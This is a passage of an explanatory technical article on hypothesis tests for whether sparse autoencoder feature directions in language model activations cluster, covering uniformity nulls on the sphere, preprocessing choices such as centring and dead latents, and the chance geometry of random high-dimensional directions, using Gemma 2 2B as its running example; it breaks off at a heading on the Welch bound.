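# Hypothesis tests for clustering of feature directions in neural network activations

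## Feature directions and what a test of uniformity asks

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work inside, describe these lists using feature directions, which are vectors that each represent one property of the text, such as its language or the presence of computer code. Researchers can now extract thousands of these vectors, and several groups have reported that directions for related features cluster together. A hypothesis test for clustering compares the observed vectors with random ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce an arrangement at least as uneven.

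Meteorologists studying wind and astronomers studying cosmic rays also need to test whether some directions occur more often than others. *An overview of uniformity tests on the hypersphere* (García-Portugués and Verdebout, 2018) reviews the methods, one of which dates back to Lord Rayleigh in 1919. Most applications concern directions in a plane or in ordinary space, whereas feature directions have thousands of coordinates, and the number of coordinates affects which tests work. Interpretability researchers have so far borrowed little from these methods. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) notes that their usual methods, such as manual inspection and correlation with a task, have no formal statistical guarantees.

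### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents each token by an activation vector, an ordered list of d real numbers. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector.

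Early interpretability work looked for meaning in neurons, the individual units of a layer. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to directions, which combine many units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction $w_i$, and features active with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ together produce the vector $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen", as if the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty. A feature may depend on the text in a complicated way, but only the step from features to activation vector has to be a sum. It is a hypothesis that real networks work like this, but a fair amount of evidence supports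 it.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to it looks slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that superposition can be worthwhile despite the interference when features are rarely active. They trained networks to compress 20 features into 5 numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important ones, at right angles to each other. As the features became rarer, it represented more than five, at first by arranging some in opposed pairs, where one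 vector is exactly the negative of the other.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models contain. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that appear to mix concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This evidence is about neurons, and the residual stream may well be different. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. A test of uniformity does not require settling this dispute, because it takes a set of directions as given. What superposition predicts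 about their geometry matters only for interpreting the result.

### How a sparse autoencoder yields a dictionary

Since nobody knows a model's feature directions in advance, researchers train a second network to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$, computes n non-negative strengths $f_1(x), \dots, f_n(x)$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, v_i .$$

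The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ form the dictionary, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained and published a large collection of SAEs in *Gemma Scope*. In their version, each strength is a linear function of $x$, set to zero wherever it falls below a learned threshold. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty proportional to the number of non-zero strengths. This favours dictionaries that can rebuild any given activation from a few vectors.

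Doubling $v_i$ and halving $f_i(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged, so the length of a dictionary vector alone carries no information. Lieberum and colleagues fix the length at one by rescaling every vector after each training step. Their final conversion changes only the offsets and thresholds, so the published vectors still have unit length and can be used as decoder directions without rescaling. They call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the language model may really use. This distinction matters here because a test on decoder directions is first a test of the dictionary, and the training procedure may itself have affected the dictionary's geometry.

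### The running example

Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google DeepMind, has 26 layers and activation vectors of 2,304 numbers (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024). Lieberum and colleagues provide SAEs with $2^{14}$ = 16,384 dictionary vectors for the residual stream after each layer. So n = 16,384 and d = 2,304, which is about seven directions per dimension. One dictionary contains 134,209,536 pairs of directions, and a set of one dictionary per layer contains 425,984 directions. Each layer has several dictionaries that differ in how many strengths are non-zero on a typical token, so an analyst has to pick one.

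Google has since followed this collection with a second one for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). The older collection has the advantage of being the subject of a well-known clustering claim. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied a dictionary of this size at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 41 non-zero strengths, and reported that features for mathematics and code lie together in one region.

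### The unit sphere and the uniform null

A vector of length one in d dimensions is a point on the unit sphere, the set of all points at distance one from the origin. For d = 2 this is a circle, and for d = 3 it is the surface of a ball. The cosine similarity of two such points is the sum of the products of their coordinates, $u^\top v = \sum_k u_k v_k$, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

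The uniform distribution on the sphere gives equal probability to regions of equal area, so rotating the sphere leaves it unchanged. To draw from it, take d independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length. This works because the density of such a normal vector depends only on its length, so no direction has an advantage over any other. The uniform null is the hypothesis that all n directions are independent draws from this distribution. Two consequences are useful for testing:

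$$E[u] = 0, \qquad E[u u^\top] = \tfrac{1}{d} I .$$

The directions average to zero and have the same spread along every axis. Even together, these two properties don't imply uniformity.

The null hypothesis has two parts, uniformity and independence, and the literature tends to test only the first. García-Portugués and Verdebout assume independent draws from an unknown distribution and test whether that distribution is uniform. Independence is a more natural assumption for cosmic rays than for a dictionary, where all 16,384 vectors come out of one training run and the update to each depends on the others. It is better to treat the uniform null as a description of a set of directions with no structure than as a serious account of how a trained dictionary arose. For Gemma Scope, the null also approximately describes the dictionary before training, since Lieberum and colleagues start from random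 vectors scaled to unit length. A departure from the null is then, to a good approximation, a result of training.

### Test statistics, p-values and power

A test needs a statistic T, a single number computed from the directions that tends to be larger when the null is false. A simple choice is the mean resultant length, which is the length of the average of all the vectors. In the running example, independent uniform directions nearly cancel, so their average has a typical length of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ = 1/128, or 0.0078. This is because the squared length is the average of all $n^2$ cosines, including the n cosines of each vector with itself. Those n cosines equal 1 and the rest average out to zero, which leaves $1/n$. A value of 0.1 would be far larger than chance produces.

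The p-value makes "far outside" precise. It is the probability of getting a T at least as large as the observed one if the null is true. The analyst fixes a level beforehand, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null when the p-value is at or below it. At a level of 0.05, the test has a 5% chance of rejecting the null when it is true.

For some statistics there is a formula for the p-value. For all of them there is simulation: draw B artificial sets of n directions from the null, compute T on each, and count the exceedances, meaning the simulated values at least as large as the observed one. Then

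$$p = \frac{1 + \text{exceedances}}{B + 1}.$$

With B = 999 and 12 exceedances, p = 13/1000 = 0.013. The formula adds one to both counts because, under the null, the observed dictionary is another draw from the same process. Its T is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, which makes the p-value valid. Without the added ones, an observed value above all the simulated values would give p = 0, which no finite number of simulations can justify. With them, p is never less than 1/(B + 1), so 999 simulations cannot give a p-value below 0.001. Each simulated dictionary in the running example takes about 38 million random numbers. These are quick to generate, but comparing every pair in each of 999 dictionaries takes rather longer.

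Power is the probability that a test rejects when the null is false, and it depends on how the null is false. García-Portugués and Verdebout describe a trade-off between specialized and general tests. A test built for one family of alternatives can be the best available within that family but fail completely outside it. A test that is consistent against every alternative, meaning that its power approaches 1 as n grows, may still be weak against any particular one at the actual sample size. So a failure to reject is informative only about departures from the null that the test had a good chance of detecting.

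Conversely, a small p-value does not imply a large effect. With more than 16,000 directions, even a very slight departure from uniformity can produce a tiny p-value. No trained dictionary is exactly uniform, so a rejection is often expected, and the kind of departure that caused it is more interesting.

### Four ways to depart from uniformity

It helps to picture points on a globe.

Suppose first that the points cover the whole globe but grow denser towards the north pole. Any one point may lie anywhere, but together they have one shared direction, north, and their average is no longer zero. This could be called a single very broad cluster, but it contains no separate groups to which an analyst could assign different features.

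If the points instead crowd into a belt around the equator, evenly on all sides, their average is again zero, but they are less spread out along the polar axis than along the other two. In a dictionary, this anisotropy would mean that the feature directions are spread more along some dimensions of the activation space than others, though there might be no gaps between them.

Clustered feature directions form dense groups with empty space between them. Clustering usually changes the mean or covariance of the directions, but not always. For example, six equal, round clusters could be centered on a sphere's two poles and at four evenly spaced points along its equator. The mean is then zero and the spread is the same along every axis, exactly as under the uniform null, so a test that uses only the mean and covariance will miss this clear case of clustering.

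Repulsion is the reverse of clustering. The closest pairs of points are further apart than they would be in a random scatter. The opposed pairs in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues are an example. Examining directions one at a time can miss repulsion. If four directions spaced 90 degrees apart in a plane are rotated together by a random angle, each is uniform on the circle by itself, but the four are not independent, because no two are ever closer than 90 degrees.

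Only the third of these pictures, the map of cities, shows clustering, but a test of uniformity may reject the null for any of the four. A one-tailed test can also miss repulsion. If the 16,384 directions formed 8,192 exactly opposed pairs, their average would be zero, every simulated dictionary would give a larger value, and the formula would return p = 1, which looks like perfect agreement with the null. Counting the simulated values that are as small as the observed one gives p = 1/1000 instead.

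Li and colleagues test the overall shape of the dictionary separately from clustering, which seems right. Their null hypothesis for the overall shape is an isotropic Gaussian cloud, which becomes the uniform null once every vector has length one. They reject it because the variances along the principal axes fall off as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 against about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. That is evidence of anisotropy, but by itself it does not bear on clusters. To test for clustering, they compare the estimated entropy of the cloud (a measure of how spread out it is) with that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. This result is harder to use because their description of it is inconsistent. They define "clustering entropy" as the amount by which the cloud's entropy falls short of the Gaussian's, so more clustering should give a larger value, but they describe the middle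 layers both as strongly clustered and as having reduced clustering entropy.

### Three densities on the sphere

Some of these pictures have standard mathematical models. In each formula, $u$ is a point on the sphere, $\mu$ is a fixed unit vector, and $c$ is whatever constant makes the total probability one.

The von Mises–Fisher distribution has density

$$f(u) = c\, \exp(\kappa\, \mu^\top u), \qquad \kappa > 0 .$$

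The von Mises–Fisher density has a single peak at $\mu$ and falls off equally in all directions, more steeply for larger $\kappa$, which makes it the usual model for one shared direction. What counts as a large $\kappa$ depends heavily on the dimension. In three dimensions, points drawn with $\kappa = 100$ cluster tightly, with an average cosine of 0.99 with $\mu$. In 2,304 dimensions, the same $\kappa$ gives an average cosine of about 0.04.

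The Watson distribution replaces the cosine by its square:

$$f(u) = c\, \exp\{\kappa\, (\mu^\top u)^2\} .$$

A vector and its negative are equally likely, so for positive κ there are two equal peaks, at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and for negative κ the probability gathers in a belt perpendicular to $\mu$. (The Watson test of uniformity on the circle is a separate thing with the same name.)

The angular central Gaussian distribution is what results from drawing a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ and dividing it by its length. Its density is

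$$f(u) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{2\pi^{d/2}}\, |\Sigma|^{-1/2} \left(u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u\right)^{-d/2} ,$$

where Γ is the gamma function and |Σ| the determinant of Σ. The density is highest along the directions in which the Gaussian cloud is longest, it is the same for $u$ and $-u$, and it reduces to the uniform density when Σ is a multiple of the identity. This makes it a natural model for anisotropy without separate clusters, as it can stretch along every axis by a different amount where the Watson distribution singles out only one.

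An analyst can model several clusters by fitting a mixture, which is a weighted sum of such densities with different centres. None of these densities can model repulsion between directions, because each describes one direction at a time, and independent draws from any density will leave some pairs close together by chance.

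## Choosing and preparing the directions

Before running a test, an analyst has to decide which vectors to test and how to prepare them. These decisions can matter more than the choice of test, because they can create or erase clusters. Whatever the choices, every simulated set should go through the same preparation as the real one, since otherwise a small p-value may only reflect the preparation.

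### Where the directions come from

Each latent of an SAE has two vectors. Its decoder vector is what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires (has a strength above zero). Its encoder vector holds the coefficients of the linear function that computes this strength, so it determines which activations make the latent fire. If all features were perpendicular, the two vectors could be the same. Under superposition, the best direction for detecting a feature also has to avoid responding to similar features, while the decoder direction only has to match the feature. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early study of a one-layer model, gives this explanation and reports a median cosine of 0.5 between a latent's two vectors. For newer dictionaries, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports an average of about 0.8 in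 most layers of Gemma 2 9B, about 0.55 in its early layers, and much lower values throughout Llama 3.1 8B.

A test on encoder vectors can miss a cluster. According to *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a latent's encoder and decoder vectors differ most when the latent has close neighbours, as the members of a cluster would. Encoder vectors can also lack a direction that the decoder vectors share. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that activations lie near a common mean direction, so a latent whose encoder vector pointed that way would fire on nearly every token. Training for sparsity prevents encoder vectors from pointing that way.

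Latents that rarely fire can also create a cluster. In the early replication, about 60% of latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these, 97.5% had an encoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, while their decoder vectors pointed in many directions. A test on that dictionary's encoder vectors would find one very large cluster of these rarely firing latents.

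Decoder directions are the better choice for most clustering claims. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered the 16,384 decoder directions of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary because their geometry shows which latents write into similar parts of the residual stream. Computing decoder directions also requires no text. In dictionaries for GPT-2, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that decoder cosines above 0.5 predict fairly well how similarly two latents fire (R² = 0.87). However, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two latents can share a decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular decoder directions and always fire together, even in a dictionary that reconstructs perfectly. A cluster of decoder directions is therefore a finding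 about what latents write, and whether they fire on the same text has to be tested separately.

Directions can also come from outside an SAE. A probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property, and its weight vector serves as a direction. Because the researcher chooses the properties, it is easy to produce clusters by accident. Fifty probes for languages and fifty for emotions may well form two groups, however the other directions in the space are arranged. Neuron weights avoid this problem and require no further training, but a neuron need not correspond to a feature. Each activation mixes many features. Clusters of activations are groups of similar tokens or documents, so they do not show that feature directions cluster.

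### Signed directions and unsigned axes

Feature strengths in an SAE are never negative, so a decoder vector and its negative mean different things. A principal component is an axis along which data vary strongly, so a vector and its negative describe the same component, and software picks one arbitrarily.

Treating arbitrary signs as real can create a false shared direction. Take 16,384 random axes in 2,304 dimensions and flip each vector, where necessary, so that its first coordinate is positive. That coordinate then averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ = 0.017 instead of zero, and the mean resultant length rises from 0.0078 to about 0.018. The test would reject decisively because of a software convention. (Principal components of a single dataset have a further problem: they are exactly perpendicular to each other, so they cannot be independent draws.)

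Ignoring meaningful signs causes the opposite problem, because it can make opposed directions look like a cluster. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents in Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that fire on more than a tenth of tokens. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors, apparently because a dictionary with non-negative strengths needs two latents to cover both ends of one line. For each latent, they computed the encoder cosine and decoder cosine with every other latent, multiplied the two, and took the largest product. Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. If an analyst drops the signs, each opposed pair becomes a pair of near-duplicates that looks like a small, very tight cluster. Decoder directions should therefore keep their signs, and the test must distinguish a direction from its opposite.

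### Subtracting the mean

Activation vectors tend to lie far from the origin, on one side of it. Scaling them to length one without first subtracting their mean puts them all in one region of the sphere. To see how large the effect is, write each vector as $m + z_i$, where $m$ is the mean and the $z_i$ are random deviations about $r$ times as long as $m$. In high dimension the deviations are nearly perpendicular to $m$ and to each other, so

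$$\cos(m + z_i,\; m + z_j) \approx \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + r^2\lVert m\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{1+r^2}.$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations of each distinct token and found r to be around 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers of Gemma 2. With r in that range, typical cosines would be about 0.7 even if the deviations had no structure. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.362 between the centres of groups of activations in Pythia-160M, a smaller model, which fell to 0.002 after the mean was removed.

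Centring removes the offset only if it comes before scaling, because scaling multiplies each vector by a different factor and the offset is then no longer the same for every vector. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives an example using unembedding vectors, which a model uses to turn its final activation into a prediction. Scaling these vectors without centring them nearly destroyed the pattern of their inner products with a reference vector, while centring them first preserved it.

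An SAE's offset $b$ can absorb the mean activation, so the decoder directions do not have to represent it. Subtracting the average of the decoder directions removes any direction they share, which is one of the departures from uniformity that a uniformity test is meant to detect. This subtraction makes sense only if the analyst wants to know about clusters beyond that shared direction, and the analyst must then rescale the vectors to length one.

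Centring does not deal with outliers either. In many models a few tokens, often the first of a text, have extremely large values in a few coordinates. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single axis accounted for 78% of the variance of centred activations in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and up to 99.9% in other models. The SAEs they trained reconstructed this axis from 38 to 106 latents that each pointed partly along it. When they repeated the training from another random start, at most 2.6% of these latents had a counterpart. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with the axis, it adds 0.09 to the cosine between them, more than four times the typical size for random directions, though their other coordinates may offset this. A small cluster may therefore come from a few outlier tokens.

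Dropping the first token cut the axis's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For an existing dictionary, the simpler remedy is to exclude latents whose squared cosine with the axis is 0.01 or more. This removed 1.6% of the active latents in their Gemma 2 2B dictionary and would remove almost no random directions. The published Gemma Scope dictionaries seem less affected, because their reconstruction scores barely change when Delisle and Tan leave the axis out, but checking for the problem takes little compute.

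### Dead latents and near-duplicates

A dead latent never fires on the text sample. Its decoder vector is left over from training and can bias a clustering test in either direction. A vector that stayed near its random starting point makes the dictionary look more uniform, while one that stopped next to a live latent creates a tight pair. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that in some dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary examined further, every such neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens.

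Removing dead latents is therefore sensible, but whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. A latent that fires on one token in a million has about a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of a million tokens. Live latents may also be close to their initial directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) forced every decoder vector to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction, and the SAE still performed well. So a uniform-looking dictionary may reflect its initialisation more than the language model.

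Near-duplicates among live latents are harder to handle. Across more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation had 1.64 times the average number of such neighbours. These pairs are not always redundant. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" had a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of only 0.21. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

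Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several similar latents. An analyst can merge latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold into one direction, which removes false clusters of copies but also removes real clusters that are tight enough. It is best to run the test both with and without merging. If the result depends on merging, the evidence for clustering comes from near-copies.

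### Weighting by use

An unweighted test counts every latent once, so it describes which directions the dictionary contains. Weighting latents by firing frequency or strength makes the test describe which directions the model uses most on a given body of text. Weighted and unweighted tests can give very different results. Suvorikova and colleagues measured the disagreement among five SAEs of a tiny model on stories about families and on stories about animals. The difference in disagreement between the two sets of stories was 1.5 standard errors from zero with equal weights, and 15 when each latent was weighted by its mean squared strength.

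Weighting also reduces the effective number of directions. If the weights $w_i$ sum to one, the squared length of the weighted average has an expected value of $\sum w_i^2$ under the uniform null, so the effective number is $1/\sum w_i^2$. In the median dictionary of Zhang and Wang, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied 7.8% of the activation. If those ten share this equally and the other 16,374 latents share the rest equally, the effective number is about 1,500 instead of 16,384, and the weighted average has a length of about 0.026 by chance alone. An analyst who compared this with the unweighted value of 0.0078 would wrongly infer a shared direction. Real weights are more uneven, so the effective number would be even smaller.

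### Why the number of directions overstates the evidence

The formulas for the uniform null treat n directions as n separate pieces of evidence. Copies show what goes wrong when they are not. Draw 15,385 independent uniform directions and copy one of them 999 times, which gives 16,384 directions in all, 1,000 of them identical. The mean resultant length is now

$$\frac{\sqrt{1000^2 + 15384}}{16384} \approx 0.0615,$$

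about eight times the chance value. With 999 simulations, the p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible. The list does contain a cluster, but every original draw was uniform, and the 1,000 members of the cluster are one draw.

Centring makes this worse. The mean is about 0.061 times the copied direction, so subtracting it tilts the other 15,384 directions away from the copies. Their average cosine with the copies becomes −0.061, roughly three times the typical chance value in magnitude. The copies still form a cluster, but the mean resultant length drops to about 0.004, so a test based on the mean does not detect the cluster.

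Real dictionaries contain milder versions of this dependence, since all the vectors come from one training run. Once some latents account for part of the activation, less reconstruction error remains to pull others towards it, which tends to spread directions out. Splitting and duplication have the opposite effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped similar decoder vectors in published dictionaries and counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of each group's variance. The median group had 2.18 latents per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B. At the GPT-2 median, about nine dimensions would capture 80% of the variance of twenty latents, so counting them as twenty independent observations would be a mistake. No formula gives the correct sample size for a whole dictionary, which is a reason to treat the training run as the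 unit of replication.

Activations depend on each other for a simpler reason: tokens from one document share a topic and a style. Suppose that an analyst collects 1,000 tokens from each of 100 documents, and that measurements within a document have a correlation of 0.05. For estimating an average, the 100,000 tokens are worth only

$$\frac{100000}{1 + 999 \times 0.05} \approx 2000$$

independent ones. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore treat the document as the independent unit. They resample whole documents and recompute everything each time. Their 95% intervals covered the true value 94.5% to 95.5% of the time in a synthetic test, but much less often when a few rare documents had a large influence. With unweighted decoder directions, the text matters only for deciding which latents are dead.

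### Choices to fix in advance

Two sources, centring or not, three cutoffs for rare latents, three for duplicates, weighting or not, and excluding the outlier axis or not already allow 144 analyses of one dictionary. Even if the null were true, about seven of them would reject it at the 0.05 level on average. An analyst should therefore write down the following before computing any statistic:

- the source of the directions, including the layer, the dictionary size and the sparsity setting
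- whether the sign of a direction has meaning
- which mean to subtract, if any, and whether this happens before scaling to length one
- the text sample, its number of tokens, and the firing frequency below which a latent drops out
- the rule for outlier tokens and for latents that point along an outlier axis
- the cosine above which two directions count as duplicates, and whether to merge them
- the weights, with equal weights as the default for claims about a dictionary
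- the unit that counts as independent: a direction, a document or a training run

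## How random directions behave in thousands of dimensions

Random directions are much less likely to fall close together in 2,304 dimensions than on a globe. If 16,384 points fall at random on a globe, each has about eleven others within three degrees. With the same number of random directions in the running example's 2,304 dimensions, nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular, and the closest pair is typically 83 degrees apart. These chance values can be calculated and are the baseline for any claim about clustering.

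### The cosine between two random directions

Fix one direction and call it north. The cosine between north and a random direction $u$ is the height of $u$ along the north axis, so its distribution depends on how much of the sphere's area lies at each height $t$. The points at height $t$ form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$. On a globe this is a circle of latitude, whose length is proportional to the radius. In d dimensions its size is proportional to the radius to the power d − 2, or $(1-t^2)^{(d-2)/2}$. The band between $t$ and $t + dt$ slopes, so its width is $dt/\sqrt{1-t^2}$. Multiplying size by width gives the density

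$$g(t) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 < t < 1 .$$

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine is equally likely. In 2,304 dimensions the exponent is 1,150.5, and the density at a cosine of 0.1 is about 100,000 times lower than at zero.

The d squared coordinates of $u$ sum to one, and by symmetry each has the same expected value. The mean squared cosine is therefore exactly 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/48, or about 0.021, for d = 2304. For small $t$, the density is roughly proportional to $e^{-dt^2/2}$, the normal curve with that standard deviation. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that the histogram of all pairwise angles, suitably rescaled, approaches a normal curve as n and d grow, however fast one grows relative to the other.

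This is a case of concentration of measure. Nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Cai and colleagues show that the probability of an angle differing from 90 degrees by ε or more is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d}\,(\cos\varepsilon)^{d-2}$, which shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the running example, all but 1.5 millionths of the area lies within 5.7 degrees of the equator.

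### What 134 million pairs produce by chance

A cosine beyond ±0.1 is nearly five standard deviations from zero. It has a probability of about 1.5 in a million for any one pair, but a dictionary has 134,209,536 pairs. Integrating the density and multiplying by the number of pairs gives these expected counts:

| Absolute cosine above | Expected pairs under the uniform null |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 million |
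| 0.08 | 16,000 |
| 0.10 | 202 |
| 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.00006 |

So about 200 pairs have cosines above 0.1 by chance. An analyst who lists the 200 most similar pairs in a dictionary and finds that they all have cosines near 0.1 has no evidence of clustering. A single pair at 0.15 would be strong evidence against the null, and the cosine of 0.7 that Zhang and Wang used to count similar latents is far higher than chance could produce.

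As Cai and colleagues note, the cosines are pairwise independent. Knowing the cosine between $u_1$ and $u_2$ doesn't help predict the cosine between $u_1$ and $u_3$, because $u_3$ is equally likely to point in any direction. The variance of each count is therefore the same as if all the cosines were independent, and the count above 0.1 has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{202}$, or 14. However, the three cosines among three directions are not jointly independent. If two directions both have a cosine of 0.9 with a third, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62.

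### The smallest angle

The closest pair of directions has the largest cosine. The number of pairs with a cosine above a high threshold $t$ approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, so the probability that no pair exceeds $t$ is about $e^{-\lambda}$. This probability is one half when $\lambda = 0.69$, which here corresponds to a threshold of 0.119, or an angle of 83.2 degrees. If opposed pairs also count, the largest absolute cosine exceeds 0.130 in 5% of random dictionaries.

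Cai and colleagues turned this argument into limit laws and proposed a test based on them. Let $\Theta$ be the smallest angle between any two of n random directions in d dimensions. As n and d grow, the behavior of $\Theta$ depends on the size of log n relative to d, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Regime | Limit of the smallest angle |
|---|---|
| log n / d → 0 | 90 degrees |
| log n / d → β, a positive constant | the angle with cosine $\sqrt{1 - e^{-4\beta}}$ |
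| log n / d → ∞ | 0 degrees |

The number of directions, n, enters the formulas only through its logarithm, so filling a high-dimensional sphere takes an enormous number of directions. In the running example, log n / d is 9.70/2,304 = 0.0042, so the first regime applies. The formula for the second regime implies that a random set in this space would need roughly $10^{72}$ directions before its closest pair reached a cosine of 0.5, whereas 16,384 directions are enough in 100 dimensions.

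In the first regime, the quantity

$$Y = 2d\,\log \sin\Theta + 4\log n - \log\log n$$

has the limiting distribution

$$P(Y \le y) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-K e^{y/2}\right), \qquad K = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

The second regime uses the same $Y$ with a different constant, and the third needs a slightly different statistic. As a check on the formula, setting the probability to one half gives $y$ = 3.88, $\log\sin\Theta$ = −0.00709 and a cosine of 0.119, which agrees with the direct calculation. For the largest absolute cosine there are twice as many ways to exceed a threshold, so K doubles to $1/\sqrt{8\pi}$, and the 5% limit is again 0.130.

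The choice of regime also matters for small sets. Cai and colleagues simulated sets of 50 directions and found that the law for a fixed dimension described the smallest angle well in two dimensions but badly in 30. Under their formula, 50 directions in 30 dimensions can have cosines as high as 0.615 by chance.

García-Portugués and Verdebout give the version of these laws for the largest absolute cosine, but their formulas have n where the dimension belongs and p where the number of directions belongs. Their rule of thumb for its size is $2\sqrt{\log p / n}$. With the roles assigned correctly, this is $2\sqrt{9.70/2304}$ = 0.130, a little above the typical value because it leaves out the smaller terms. If p is read as the dimension and n as the number of directions, it is 0.043, and every random dictionary would seem to contain improbably close pairs.

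### Why the eigenvalues of uniform data are unequal

Analysts often summarise the shape of a set of directions by the eigenvalues of the matrix

$$S = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i u_i^\top .$$

Each eigenvalue of S measures the spread along one principal axis. Under the uniform null, the expected value of S is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal one. The eigenvalues computed from random data are still unequal, so unequal eigenvalues alone are not evidence of anisotropy.

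Random directions are spread unevenly along their principal axes because those axes are chosen using the sample itself. Along an axis fixed in advance, the spread of 16,384 random directions differs from 1 by only about 1%. The first principal axis is the one along which the sample is most spread out, and in 2,304 dimensions there are so many axes to choose from that its spread is far above typical. The last principal axis is the one along which the sample is least spread out, so its spread is far below typical.

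The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the resulting distribution. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), Marchenko and Pastur established it in 1967 for samples in which n and d grow with a fixed ratio γ = d/n. For γ ≤ 1, the eigenvalues λ have the limiting density

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma})^2,$$

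between $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and zero elsewhere. In the running example γ = 2,304/16,384 = 0.1406 and its square root is 0.375. The eigenvalues therefore run from $0.625^2$ = 0.39 to $1.375^2$ = 1.89, so the longest axis of a perfectly uniform dictionary has almost five times the variance of the shortest. A plot of the sorted eigenvalues slopes downwards all the way, and the power-law slopes that Li and colleagues measured need comparing with this slope, not with a flat line.

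The range narrows slowly as the number of directions grows. With 100 directions per dimension instead of seven, the eigenvalues would still run from 0.81 to 1.21. The limit depends only on the ratio of dimension to sample size, not on the distribution of the data, according to *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (2024). The classical proof assumes independent coordinates, but the coordinates of a unit vector are dependent because their squares must add up to one. This makes little difference here because a uniform direction is a normal vector divided by its length, and in 2,304 dimensions that length varies by only about 1.5%. *Marchenko-Pastur law for tensor powers of exchangeable unconditional vectors* (2026) reports that Pajor and Pastur later proved the law for a wider class of vectors with dependent coordinates.

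### The Welch bound

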